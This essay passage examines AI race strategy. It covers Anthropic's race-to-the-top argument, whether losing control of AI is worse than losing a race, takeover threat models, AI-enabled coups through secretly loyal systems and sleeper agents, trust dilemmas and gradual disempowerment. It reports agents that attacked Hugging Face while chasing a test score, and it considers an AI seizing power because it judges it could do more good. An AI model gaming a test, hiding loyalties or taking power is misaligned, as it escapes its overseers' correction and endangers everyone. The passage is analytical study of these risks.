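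He insists that the race to the top doesn't mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." In the formula, rushing is meant to lower o, while the race to the top is meant to lower q, which makes everyone safer even if the careful company loses.

Amodei also admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A company has more influence when it leads, but it also speeds up the whole field, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. In the invented example, if the leader delays for three months and its conduct lowers the careless rival's q from 90% to 60%, the total risk falls by 3 points. If staying in front also takes away one month of the leader's safety work, the total rises by about 2 points, before counting the time that the rival also loses. That leaves a net reduction of about 1 point, even though the rival became far safer.

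The rival's standards matter more when the rival is more likely to win. With a six-month delay, which gives the rival an even chance of overtaking, the same improvement in q would be worth 15 points. The race to the top is therefore most valuable when the careful company is most likely to be overtaken.

A company may not need to lead to improve its rivals' practices. Amodei writes in a footnote that the race to the top also works from behind, though less powerfully. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's remark that "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz responds to the footnote by arguing that Anthropic's lead induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. His dispute with Amodei is largely about how hard alignment is. The tradeoff is poor if even the best practices are far from good enough, as Mowshowitz believes, but better if careful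 engineering can solve the problem, as Amodei believes.

People who worry about AI have long disagreed about this kind of strategy. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists successful but careful AI projects as one of four kinds of helpful work, but notes that much of its audience assumes such projects do more harm than good.

### Have safety practices spread?

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of written safety policies. In 2023 Anthropic published the first policy that tied precautions to a model's dangerous capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies. These policies were also a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The laws may be the most important result, because rivals have to obey them even if they wouldn't adopt such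 policies voluntarily.

It is less clear how much of this Anthropic caused. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped design such policies, describes working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the basic idea. Other companies might have adopted it even if Anthropic had not gone first. CA23, who is generally critical of Anthropic's strategy, still concludes that the company probably improved some competitors' practices.

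A company can also adopt a safety policy without behaving safely. By early 2026, the policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI allowed them to loosen their safeguards if rivals were careless. Both faced the same competition, so Anthropic may not have been copying OpenAI, but their example shows that leading companies can converge on looser promises as well as stricter ones.

A more recent case is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access much like an employee's. Amodei called for them in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic has begun working with some. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. This suggests the idea is spreading, though a voluntary recommendation is weaker evidence than a rival letting evaluators in.

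Anthropic's wider record is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who listed actions he thought contradicted the company's call for restraint. These included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Calvin also noted that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI development tasks.

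Amodei replied by citing choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its support for SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological weapons and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He said the computing deals and research spending were ordinary business that predated his call for pacing, and accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. He thinks the costly choices far outweigh Calvin's list.

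The sacrifices show that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but they don't necessarily affect rivals. Biological safeguards on Claude, for example, don't by themselves make another company's model controllable. Support for SB 53 is more relevant because the law also applies to competitors. But the spending on faster AI research could directly reduce the time everyone has to prepare. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

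Even if Anthropic is the safest company in the race, comparing it with its rivals takes the race for granted. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you could do it more safely than your competitors. He is confident that anyone who does so takes on a greater duty to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary. By that standard, a careful leader should judge its pauses partly by whether they make it easier for everyone to stop.

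## Is losing control worse than losing the race?

How much danger a country or company should accept to stay ahead depends on what it would lose by falling behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this potential loss "enmity" and take it as given in their model, but participants in the AI race debate disagree widely about how great it should be.

Suppose that a country can race harder. This raises the chance of a loss of control by a percentage points. It also lowers, by b points, the chance that a rival wins and keeps control of its AI. Count a loss of control as a harm of 1 and such a rival victory as a harm of e. Racing harder then reduces the expected harm if

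e × b > a.

If racing harder cuts the rival's chance of a controlled victory from 40% to 20%, b is 20. The table shows how much extra risk of losing control would be worth accepting in return:

| Harm of a rival's controlled victory (e) | Extra risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Up to 2 points |
| 0.5 | Up to 10 points |
| 1 | Up to 20 points |
| 1.5 | Up to 30 points |

In the last row, the country would rather lose control of AI than lose to its rival. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes states like this, which race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse.

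### How bad, and for how long?

Philosophers call an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential an existential catastrophe. Following Toby Ord, Bales (2025) gives three examples in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Losing the race could be as final as losing control if it led to such a dictatorship, but most defeats would leave people able to change things later.

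| Outcome | Who suffers | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Everyone, including its makers | No |
| AI takes control but people survive | Probably everyone | Only if the AI let them |
| One person or group rules the world through obedient AI | Nearly everyone else | Perhaps not |
| A rival state becomes the strongest power | The states it dominates | Probably, in time |
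| A company finishes second | Its owners and staff | Yes |

The comparison is easy for companies, since no loss of market share is as bad as extinction, but it is harder for states. A company that defends racing on moral grounds has to argue that its rivals would build more dangerous AI or use it for worse purposes.

### The case that losing control is worse

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the steps of their argument.

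Developers build a modern AI system by running an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by designing each part. Nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave in new situations. Training also shapes a system's goals only indirectly. Evolution favoured people who looked for energy-rich food, which gave them a taste for sweetness, and their descendants now make sweeteners that contain no energy. An AI trained to win people's approval might similarly acquire a goal that, with enough power, it could best achieve in ways that harm them. It could do this without hating anyone, just as people destroy the orangutan's habitat because they want the land.

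Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose the resulting conflict, because AI can copy itself, think faster and work without rest. They compare this to playing a strong chess program, which will predictably win even though nobody can predict its moves.

They also think there would be no second chance. Researchers can test an alignment method only on systems too weak to take over, but it has to work on systems that could. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, in the book's online supplement, explains that giving a weak system fake opportunities to seize power does not solve this, because a system that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real opportunity.

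If they are right, it makes no difference who wins. Another page of the supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, rejects the idea that well-meaning developers would get well-meaning AI, because an AI's preferences "aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." If so, a rival would have almost no chance of winning and keeping control of its AI, so b would be close to zero and racing would prevent almost no harm, however terrible a rival's victory would be.

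In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide" and predict that leaders who understood this would sign a treaty to save their own lives. They concede that a reckless state might gamble if it believed AI had a 95% chance of bringing it great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Their prediction therefore depends on leaders believing that disaster is nearly certain.

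That near-certainty is the weakest part of the case. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book assumes a sharp threshold between superintelligent AI and everything before it. If capabilities rise gradually, researchers can learn from failures in systems only slightly weaker than the dangerous ones.

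The Hugging Face attack gives some support to both sides. The agents pursued a test score in ways that nobody wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But OpenAI was able to stop the failure and study it. Nobody knows yet whether the lessons will apply to systems that nobody can stop.

People disagree much less about how bad the outcome would be than about how likely it is. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project also expects takeover and extinction by default, but Luisa Rodriguez reports that he puts the odds of a better future at roughly 25 to 30%. Even someone who thought extinction ten times less likely than he does would have reason to take it very seriously, because no later generation could repair it.

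### The case that losing the race is worse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. He compares the advantage this would bring to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, whose military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had about as many troops and tanks, and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

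Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War, and if AI improved very quickly, a few months might be enough. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they were used, by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and shooting down anything it launched.

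He also thinks such a defeat could be permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might turn against them. With obedient robots in those jobs and AI checking every citizen for disloyalty, a ruler would have no coup or uprising to fear. Aschenbrenner says his case rests only partly on democracies having better values. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he also wants to protect societies that can discover and correct their mistakes. The same argument is a reason to fear extinction, which would end such correction.

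He takes loss of control seriously too. He thinks a secure lead reduces both dangers, because the leader can use part of it to make its systems safe, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point. That would be possible with a lead of two years but not two months. He considers a safety treaty between close rivals unrealistic, since each would gain too much by secretly breaking it. Once an American victory was certain, he would have the United States offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

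If Aschenbrenner is right, *a* in the formula could be negative, and trying to win would be the safer choice on both counts. But trying to build a long lead may provoke the close race he fears. He himself expects rivals to have a strong incentive to disable each other's computing clusters before anyone gains an irreversible lead. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a matter of national security makes this dangerous world more likely. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes the related criticism that Amodei ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another.

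Amodei warns against letting authoritarian states be the first to build "powerful AI", which *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Millions of copies could work at once, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

### Would a lead in AI lead to domination?

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes two reasons Amodei gives for fearing a Chinese lead. The first is that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. The second is that even if Chinese projects avoided those risks, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The first is another reason to fear loss of control, so only the second makes losing the race a disaster in itself.

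Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". A better model helps an army only if it lets the army do something its enemy cannot counter, on a large scale and for long enough to matter. Drones also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and trained soldiers. One country could have the best model while the other had more AI working in its factories and vehicles.

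Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. Amodei partly addresses this in the quoted passage, where he claims only that China could dominate democracies if it avoided the alignment risks.

Aschenbrenner describes in more detail how a lead could become domination. In one route, AI designs new weapons, automated factories mass-produce them, and the rival cannot catch up in time. The fastest route he describes is hacking good enough to shut down a rival's armed forces, which requires no factories. But he also thinks poor security makes it easy for China to steal American methods. While that remains true, neither side can keep a lead for long, so a decisive victory is less likely for either. His argument therefore depends on the much stronger security he recommends.

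Another uncertainty is whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House and RAND, treats the question as open. If the loser of the race could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it would be much harder to conquer or coerce, and e would be well below 1.

Winning the race might not prevent the permanent dictatorship that Aschenbrenner describes. A government can run a robot police force and total surveillance without the world's best AI, as long as its own is capable and obedient enough. China could finish second and still make its regime permanent. The United States could prevent this only by interfering in China's affairs, which Aschenbrenner's proposed deal rules out.

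### Rule by a few people

The winning country could also become a dictatorship. A 2025 report from Forethought, a research organisation, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. In the post that introduces it, *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, one of its authors, considers the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. The report describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

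- AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate.
- Someone inside an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which they would then build into the systems they helped to create.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

The report illustrates these with an invented story set in 2030. The US government merges its AI projects for national security and puts one man in charge. He replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, and that AI makes every later system secretly loyal to him as well. The armed forces adopt these systems, and he eventually uses them to take over the country. No experiment has tested the whole sequence, though researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals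 until they can act on them.

The formula assigns no harm to the outcome where one's own side wins and keeps control of its AI. But that victory could put one person in charge of the world, which weakens the case for racing.

In a rough research note for Forethought, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson leans towards thinking that rule by a person who seized power would be worse than rule by AI. He expects AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does, because evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers train AI to be helpful and honest and can monitor it closely.

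But a person or system that seizes power is unlikely to be average. Suppose, for illustration, that moral quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 among AI systems. If only those below −1 seize power, about 16% of each group will do so. Those people will average about −1.5, and those AI systems about −2.1. In this example, AI is better on average, but the AI systems that seize power are worse than the people who do.

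Davidson thinks this kind of calculation is too pessimistic about AI, because whether a system seizes power depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it accepts correction and respects rules. An AI with good goals might take over because it thought it could do more good in power. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that its values were bad. People who seize power, by contrast, are often unusually selfish, and some are vengeful or sadistic.

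Yudkowsky and Soares would reject Davidson's assumption that AI would probably want things people recognise as good. Davidson acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong, because future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with relatively little training in kindness. This worry has become more serious since he wrote the note, because agents determined to complete their tasks have attacked Hugging Face.

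His comparison is also about how well the ruler would use the future by human moral standards. Someone who cares most about people alive today may give much more weight to the chance that an AI takeover would kill them. In the online discussion of the note, one commenter recalls that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better.

### The alignment dilemma

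If both AI and people might abuse such power, solving alignment will not be enough. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes an apparent dilemma. A misaligned AGI might disempower humanity to pursue its own goals, while an aligned AGI would do what certain people wanted, and they might use it to dominate everyone else.

Their argument about misaligned AGI rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power and resources help with almost any goal. One objection is that moderate power is enough for most goals, and that seizing more takes effort and brings risks. They reply that taking over would take little effort for a sufficiently superior AGI. Extreme power would also help with open-ended goals such as "maximise pleasure", though not with limited ones such as "have fun tonight". Even if an AGI had better ways to reach its goal, it could seek power as well,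 just as people who drink water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

Another objection is that an AGI may act on many separate habits instead of pursuing one goal consistently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that any system worth calling AGI could plan, and so would see that power is useful. Habits can be dangerous too, since training reinforces the ones that work. They accept that systems with limited goals or without consistent planning might be less dangerous, so misalignment may not always lead to takeover.

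Alignment need not always lead to misuse either. If an AGI served the interests of everyone who matters morally, no group could use it against the rest. Alignment also varies in degree and kind. A system that follows its users' wishes as they change is easier to misuse, while one that keeps the goals it was given may no longer match what people want. For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the conflict a trade-off that depends on circumstances rather than a dilemma that is true by definition.

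They think some widely used techniques do make misuse easier in practice:

- Learning from feedback trains a model on ratings of its answers by people or by another AI. This makes it more helpful and honest, including to people with dangerous aims. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a small amount of further training can cheaply undo this.
- Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering the patterns inside it that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Someone could use the same method to make it dishonest.
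- Corrigibility means that a system lets people correct it. Whoever controls it can then also redirect it towards harmful ends.

The size of this effect depends on who has access. Anyone who can use a model can try to trick it into ignoring its rules, but only someone with access to its inner workings can use representation engineering. Usually only the developers, a government that controls them, or someone who has stolen the model has that access, but everyone has it if the developers publish the model.

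Their argument is more convincing about powerful insiders than about ordinary users. A developer or government that can retrain a model can remove its safeguards, and needs alignment techniques to make the model reliably obedient. The effect of extra safety research on ordinary misuse is harder to estimate, because companies would train models to be helpful anyway, for commercial reasons.

The hardest choice is how corrigible an AGI should be, that is, how far it should accept its owners' control. An AGI that refused to help with a coup would protect people from its owners, but it might also refuse to let those owners correct a mistake in its values. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* worries that if developers gave such a system bad values, they could never fix them. Another replies that refusing to help with a coup is a natural extension of refusing to help build a bomb.

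Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not recommend giving up on alignment, which may still be worth its side effects. They want more research on controlling AI without trusting its goals, and on robustness, which means that a system keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to trick it. But a perfectly robust system might be impossible to correct if its original goals were bad.

### How each ranking changes the policy

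Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone should want nobody to build it, even if a treaty left a rival slightly ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares would allow military force against a state that insisted on building it. If they are wrong about how likely disaster is, the world could fight a war to prevent a disaster that would not have happened.

Someone who mainly fears a rival's victory should want strong security, a long lead and a willingness to use part of that lead to work on safety. The last is essential because a country that never uses its lead this way gains none of the safety Aschenbrenner promises.

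Fear of a domestic dictator is a reason to divide power among several projects and to check AI systems for secret loyalties. But the projects may race one another, which can increase the risk of losing control of AI. The discussion of *AI-enabled coups* shows how much it matters which outcome is worse. One commenter supposes that human takeover would destroy a tenth of the future's value and AI takeover nearly all of it. Under those assumptions, a coup that ended the risk of AI takeover would be an improvement whenever that risk was above 10%.

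One reply argues that this reasoning is flawed because a coup leader has to trust AI with the takeover, which gives a misaligned system an easy chance to keep the power for itself. If a human ends up in charge, alignment was probably going well. If the remaining risk of AI takeover in such a case is only 3%, the coup would sacrifice 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of about 3%. The coup also might not end the international race.

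Some measures make sense whichever danger one considers worse. Davidson recommends alignment audits and protection against insiders who tamper with training, since both would make coups and AI takeover harder. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also recommend slower competition, outside risk assessments and clear liability for harm. They are less sure about publishing powerful models. Publishing prevents a few people from monopolising AI and helps independent safety researchers, but it also lets more people misuse the models or remove their safeguards.

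Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers can measure whether alignment methods that work on one generation of models still work on the next, though they cannot safely test the step to a system able to take over. They can also have one team train a hidden loyalty into a model and see whether another team finds it. Governments can study how quickly rivals copy a new capability, how long it takes to turn that capability into usable weapons, and whether AI can find submarines or disable military networks. If leads last only months and nuclear deterrents survive, the case for accepting a higher risk of losing control to win the race is much weaker.

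In January 2026, Amodei wrote that much stronger government action would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he was arguing that AI companies should slow down, and in November he called for a law requiring the whole industry to do so. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when people can undo a mistake, but there might be no conclusive proof that AI can permanently take control until it has done so.

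Evidence cannot show how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with extinction. Some people would accept almost any regime that left humanity alive, while others think endless cruelty would be worse than extinction. The two groups could choose different policies even if they agreed on every probability.

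## Are the two dangers really one problem?

Some writers see losing control and losing the race as closely linked, whereas asking which is worse treats them as separate dangers. These writers make three different claims, which people often confuse. The first is that racing causes loss of control. The second is that competition can by itself take control away from people, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. The third and boldest is that both dangers lie on a single scale, which measures how much control people still have over what happens.

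Solving alignment would remove most of the danger of an AI race if racing is dangerous only because it leads to badly aligned AI, but not if competition itself takes control away from humans.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument, made by Aschenbrenner among others, that the United States must build superintelligence before China does. Katzke and Futerman accept the argument's assumptions and try to show that anyone who believes them should oppose a race.

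The case for racing needs two assumptions. Superintelligence must give the first state to build it a decisive strategic advantage, and states must be rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. Without such an advantage, a state could tolerate coming second. Without well-informed rivals, it would have nobody to race. Katzke and Futerman derive three dangers from these assumptions:

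- War: a rival that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack the leader's data centres before the leader succeeds.
- Loss of control: a system that can defeat every army can also defeat the state that built it. A lead is also most likely to be decisive if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves very little time to make it safe.
- Concentration of power: the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states.

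A leader could avoid war in three ways, but each undermines the case for racing. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then they would not be racing. It might keep its project secret, but huge data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide. Its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Better security would stop spies from stealing the leader's work and ending its lead, but it would also give rivals more reason to attack.

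### A dilemma of trust

People often describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. With the numbers from their example, a state's payoffs are:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
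|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(The table printed in their paper gives the 2 to the state that holds back alone, but their argument works only with the 0 and the 2 this way round.)

Changing one number turns this into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that a state racing alone earns 12, because it expects to win safely and dominate its rival:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
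|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 12 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the state should race whatever its rival does, so a promise to hold back is worthless unless someone enforces it. In the trust dilemma, the state should do whatever it expects its rival to do. Two states can therefore both hold back without enforcement if they trust each other, but they will race if they don't. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model face a similar choice at a hazard of 0.2.

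If a state's rival holds back with probability p, the state's average payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, so the state needs to be just over 11% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still keep both sides from racing.

That conclusion depends heavily on the payoffs. If a state feared domination so much that holding back alone was worth −20 instead of 0, p would have to exceed 72%. Katzke and Futerman give their own example in which a rational state races. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, it will build its own.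 Inspections that cut the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

A country's interests can also differ from its leaders' interests. Katzke and Futerman count concentration of power as a reason for a state to hold back, but a president or general who expected to hold that power might welcome it. Such leaders could then face a prisoner's dilemma even if their citizens faced a trust dilemma.

### When do states face a trust dilemma?

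*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, which ruins both states. A state that pauses has no risk of losing control of its own system but is less likely to win. The trust dilemma is only one of the model's four possible results.

The result depends mainly on how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a loss of control. As in the previous section, let loss of control be a harm of 1 and a rival's controlled victory a harm of e. When luck plays only a small part in who wins, the paper's formulas give these ranges:

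| Result | Evenly matched states | Leader has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | e above 0.39 | e above 0.51 |
| Trust dilemma | e from 0.10 to 0.39 | Never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | e from 0.21 to 0.51 |
| Both pause | e below 0.10 | e below 0.21 |

If two states are evenly matched and only one races, that state's chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%. That gain is worth a 15% risk of disaster only if a rival's victory would be bad enough. A leader with a 90% chance of winning has less to gain by racing. But if it pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance from 10% to 33% by racing, so the leader's caution may tempt the laggard to take that risk.

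*The Manhattan Trap* is therefore right about only some states. Two evenly matched states face a prisoner's dilemma if they consider a rival's victory half as bad as losing control, but a trust dilemma if they consider it a quarter as bad. Much of the dispute over whether cooperation is realistic is thus about how bad a rival's victory would be compared with losing control.

Uncertainty about who will win makes a mutual pause more likely. If luck matters twice as much, evenly matched states always race only when e is above 0.57, and always pause when it is below 0.32. Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a mutual pause now, but that there will be more as fear of losing control spreads. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and international summits since 2023. This is good evidence that concern has grown, but weaker evidence that it has grown among the few leaders who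 would decide whether to pause. In September 2026, President Trump still insisted that the United States was leading and would continue to lead.

### Three risks, and a different winner

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that races may be overtaken, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. The first two risks are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new.

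They describe several routes to war besides an attack on data centres. Military AI could leave less time for decisions in a crisis and tempt weaker states to automate the launch of nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. But they are more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival to stop its research. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is close, which would make an early war less likely but also make leaders less careful about losing control.

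A race also makes it easier for one careless or mistaken developer to cause a disaster for everyone. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one of them does so is 41%.

The paper closes by warning that AI itself may win the race, citing Katja Grace's 2023 article *AI Is Not an Arms Race*. The state that finishes first in an ordinary arms race at least owns the weapon, but a state that finishes first with a superintelligence it cannot control has gained nothing, and its citizens are no better off than those of the state that came second. Any comparison of an American victory with a Chinese one has to include a third outcome, in which neither state controls the AI.

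China may not be in a race to superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see less secrecy and weaker controls on technology than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear sign in China's public conduct that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and organisations associated with the United States had almost entirely created the story that China is racing. American conduct is also inconsistent with a race, since the government has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

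Public conduct is limited evidence of secret plans. There is also some evidence on the other side. In 2025, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, along with investments of over $53 billion. But this is better evidence of a race between companies than of one between states. In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief can be enough to start a race. If the United States wrongly concludes that China is racing, it will race as well, which will give China a reason to race too.

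### Losing control without a rebellion

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if researchers solved alignment and every AI system did what its owner asked. According to the paper, markets and governments serve people fairly well today largely because they can't function without them. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of the economy, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI did all this work, people could still vote and shop, but companies and governments would have much less reason to care what they wanted. Similarly, governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

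Competition drives much of this change. A company that has people approve every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, so it loses business. A state that keeps people in charge of its defence and economy may fall behind one that doesn't. Each step makes sense to the company or state that takes it, and the change can happen without any AI system rebelling.

At first people might not notice, because they could be getting richer. If the economy grew twentyfold while people's share of it fell from all to a tenth, they would be twice as wealthy as before but control only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

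Using one institution to repair another may just move the problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Acting alone is no easier here than in a race to superintelligence. A country that gives up some of AI's economic benefits to keep its people in charge may be left weak in a world where the strongest countries are those whose people have the least say. Its rivals could get ahead just by using the same AI more freely, without building anything more dangerous.

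### The same ending by different routes

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells several versions of a story about this process. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. The companies that automate fastest beat the others and begin to trade mainly among themselves. Countries with strict rules loosen them or fall behind. The companies sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove in court that they are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies are not serving their interests, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water.

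Every version ends the same way because competition drives all of them. Critch compares this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to go somewhere else than to persuade one person. Critch sees the erosion of safety standards in an AI race as another case of this.

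Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection might also make AI systems themselves worse. It occurs whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. AI agents could meet all three conditions, because companies adapt them to different uses, base new versions on old ones and copy whatever works.

Suppose some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught breaking it. Agents with the looser instruction have more options, so they will tend to earn more and spread. If they begin with 1% of the market and their numbers grow 10% faster each month than those of the law-abiding agents, they will have half of it in about four years. Hendrycks calls such agents "selfish", which means only that their behaviour helps them spread at the expense of others. Agents can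 be selfish in this sense without anyone designing them to be.

But people do much of the selecting, and customers and courts can reward good behaviour where they can recognise it. Hendrycks points out that an agent may also spread just by appearing useful. So competition should make AI safer where customers and regulators can check its work, and less safe where they can't.

### How convincing is the gradual story?

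None of this shows how likely gradual disempowerment is. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Critch later put the additional chance of human extinction by this route at 50%, but that is a personal judgement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to notice what was happening and change course.

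The last step is the hardest to believe. If every system served its owners, it is not obvious why any would let them run out of food. An AI running a company could warn the board, and an enormously rich economy could feed everyone at little cost. For this to end in disaster, boards must keep telling their systems to work faster and consult them less because other boards are doing the same, and companies must fail to agree on a limit that nearly all of them would want. They might well fail, but very capable AI could also help them negotiate. Keeping human control would then depend on whether rivals can trust one another, as in the trust dilemma.

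Even a country with no rivals could hand over its government to AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments may prefer AI to human officials because it costs less in the long run, works without rest and doesn't take bribes.

Some definitions of loss of control exclude gradual disempowerment, because each system is doing what its owner asked. But the systems together produce a result that most people don't want and can no longer stop, and the fact that each system followed instructions would be little comfort to anyone living with that result.

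### One scale or two?

If competition can take control away without any rebellion, perhaps both dangers belong on one scale, which measures how much people decide what happens. A company that skips a safety test because of a rival has moved a little way down, since competition partly determined its choice. A takeover by AI would be at the bottom, where nothing people want makes any difference. Critch comes close to this view by treating safety races and the gradual loss of human control as products of the same kind of process.

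If the two dangers were really one, neither could exist without the other. Yet it is possible to find or imagine an example of every combination:

| | People keep control | People lose control |
|---|---|---|
| No race | One careful laboratory builds safe AI and sells it at a price that gives nobody a reason to build a rival | A company with no rivals builds a misaligned superintelligence |
| Race | Companies compete, but people can still stop their systems | Rivals rush out a system that nobody can stop, or hand over decisions that they can never take back |

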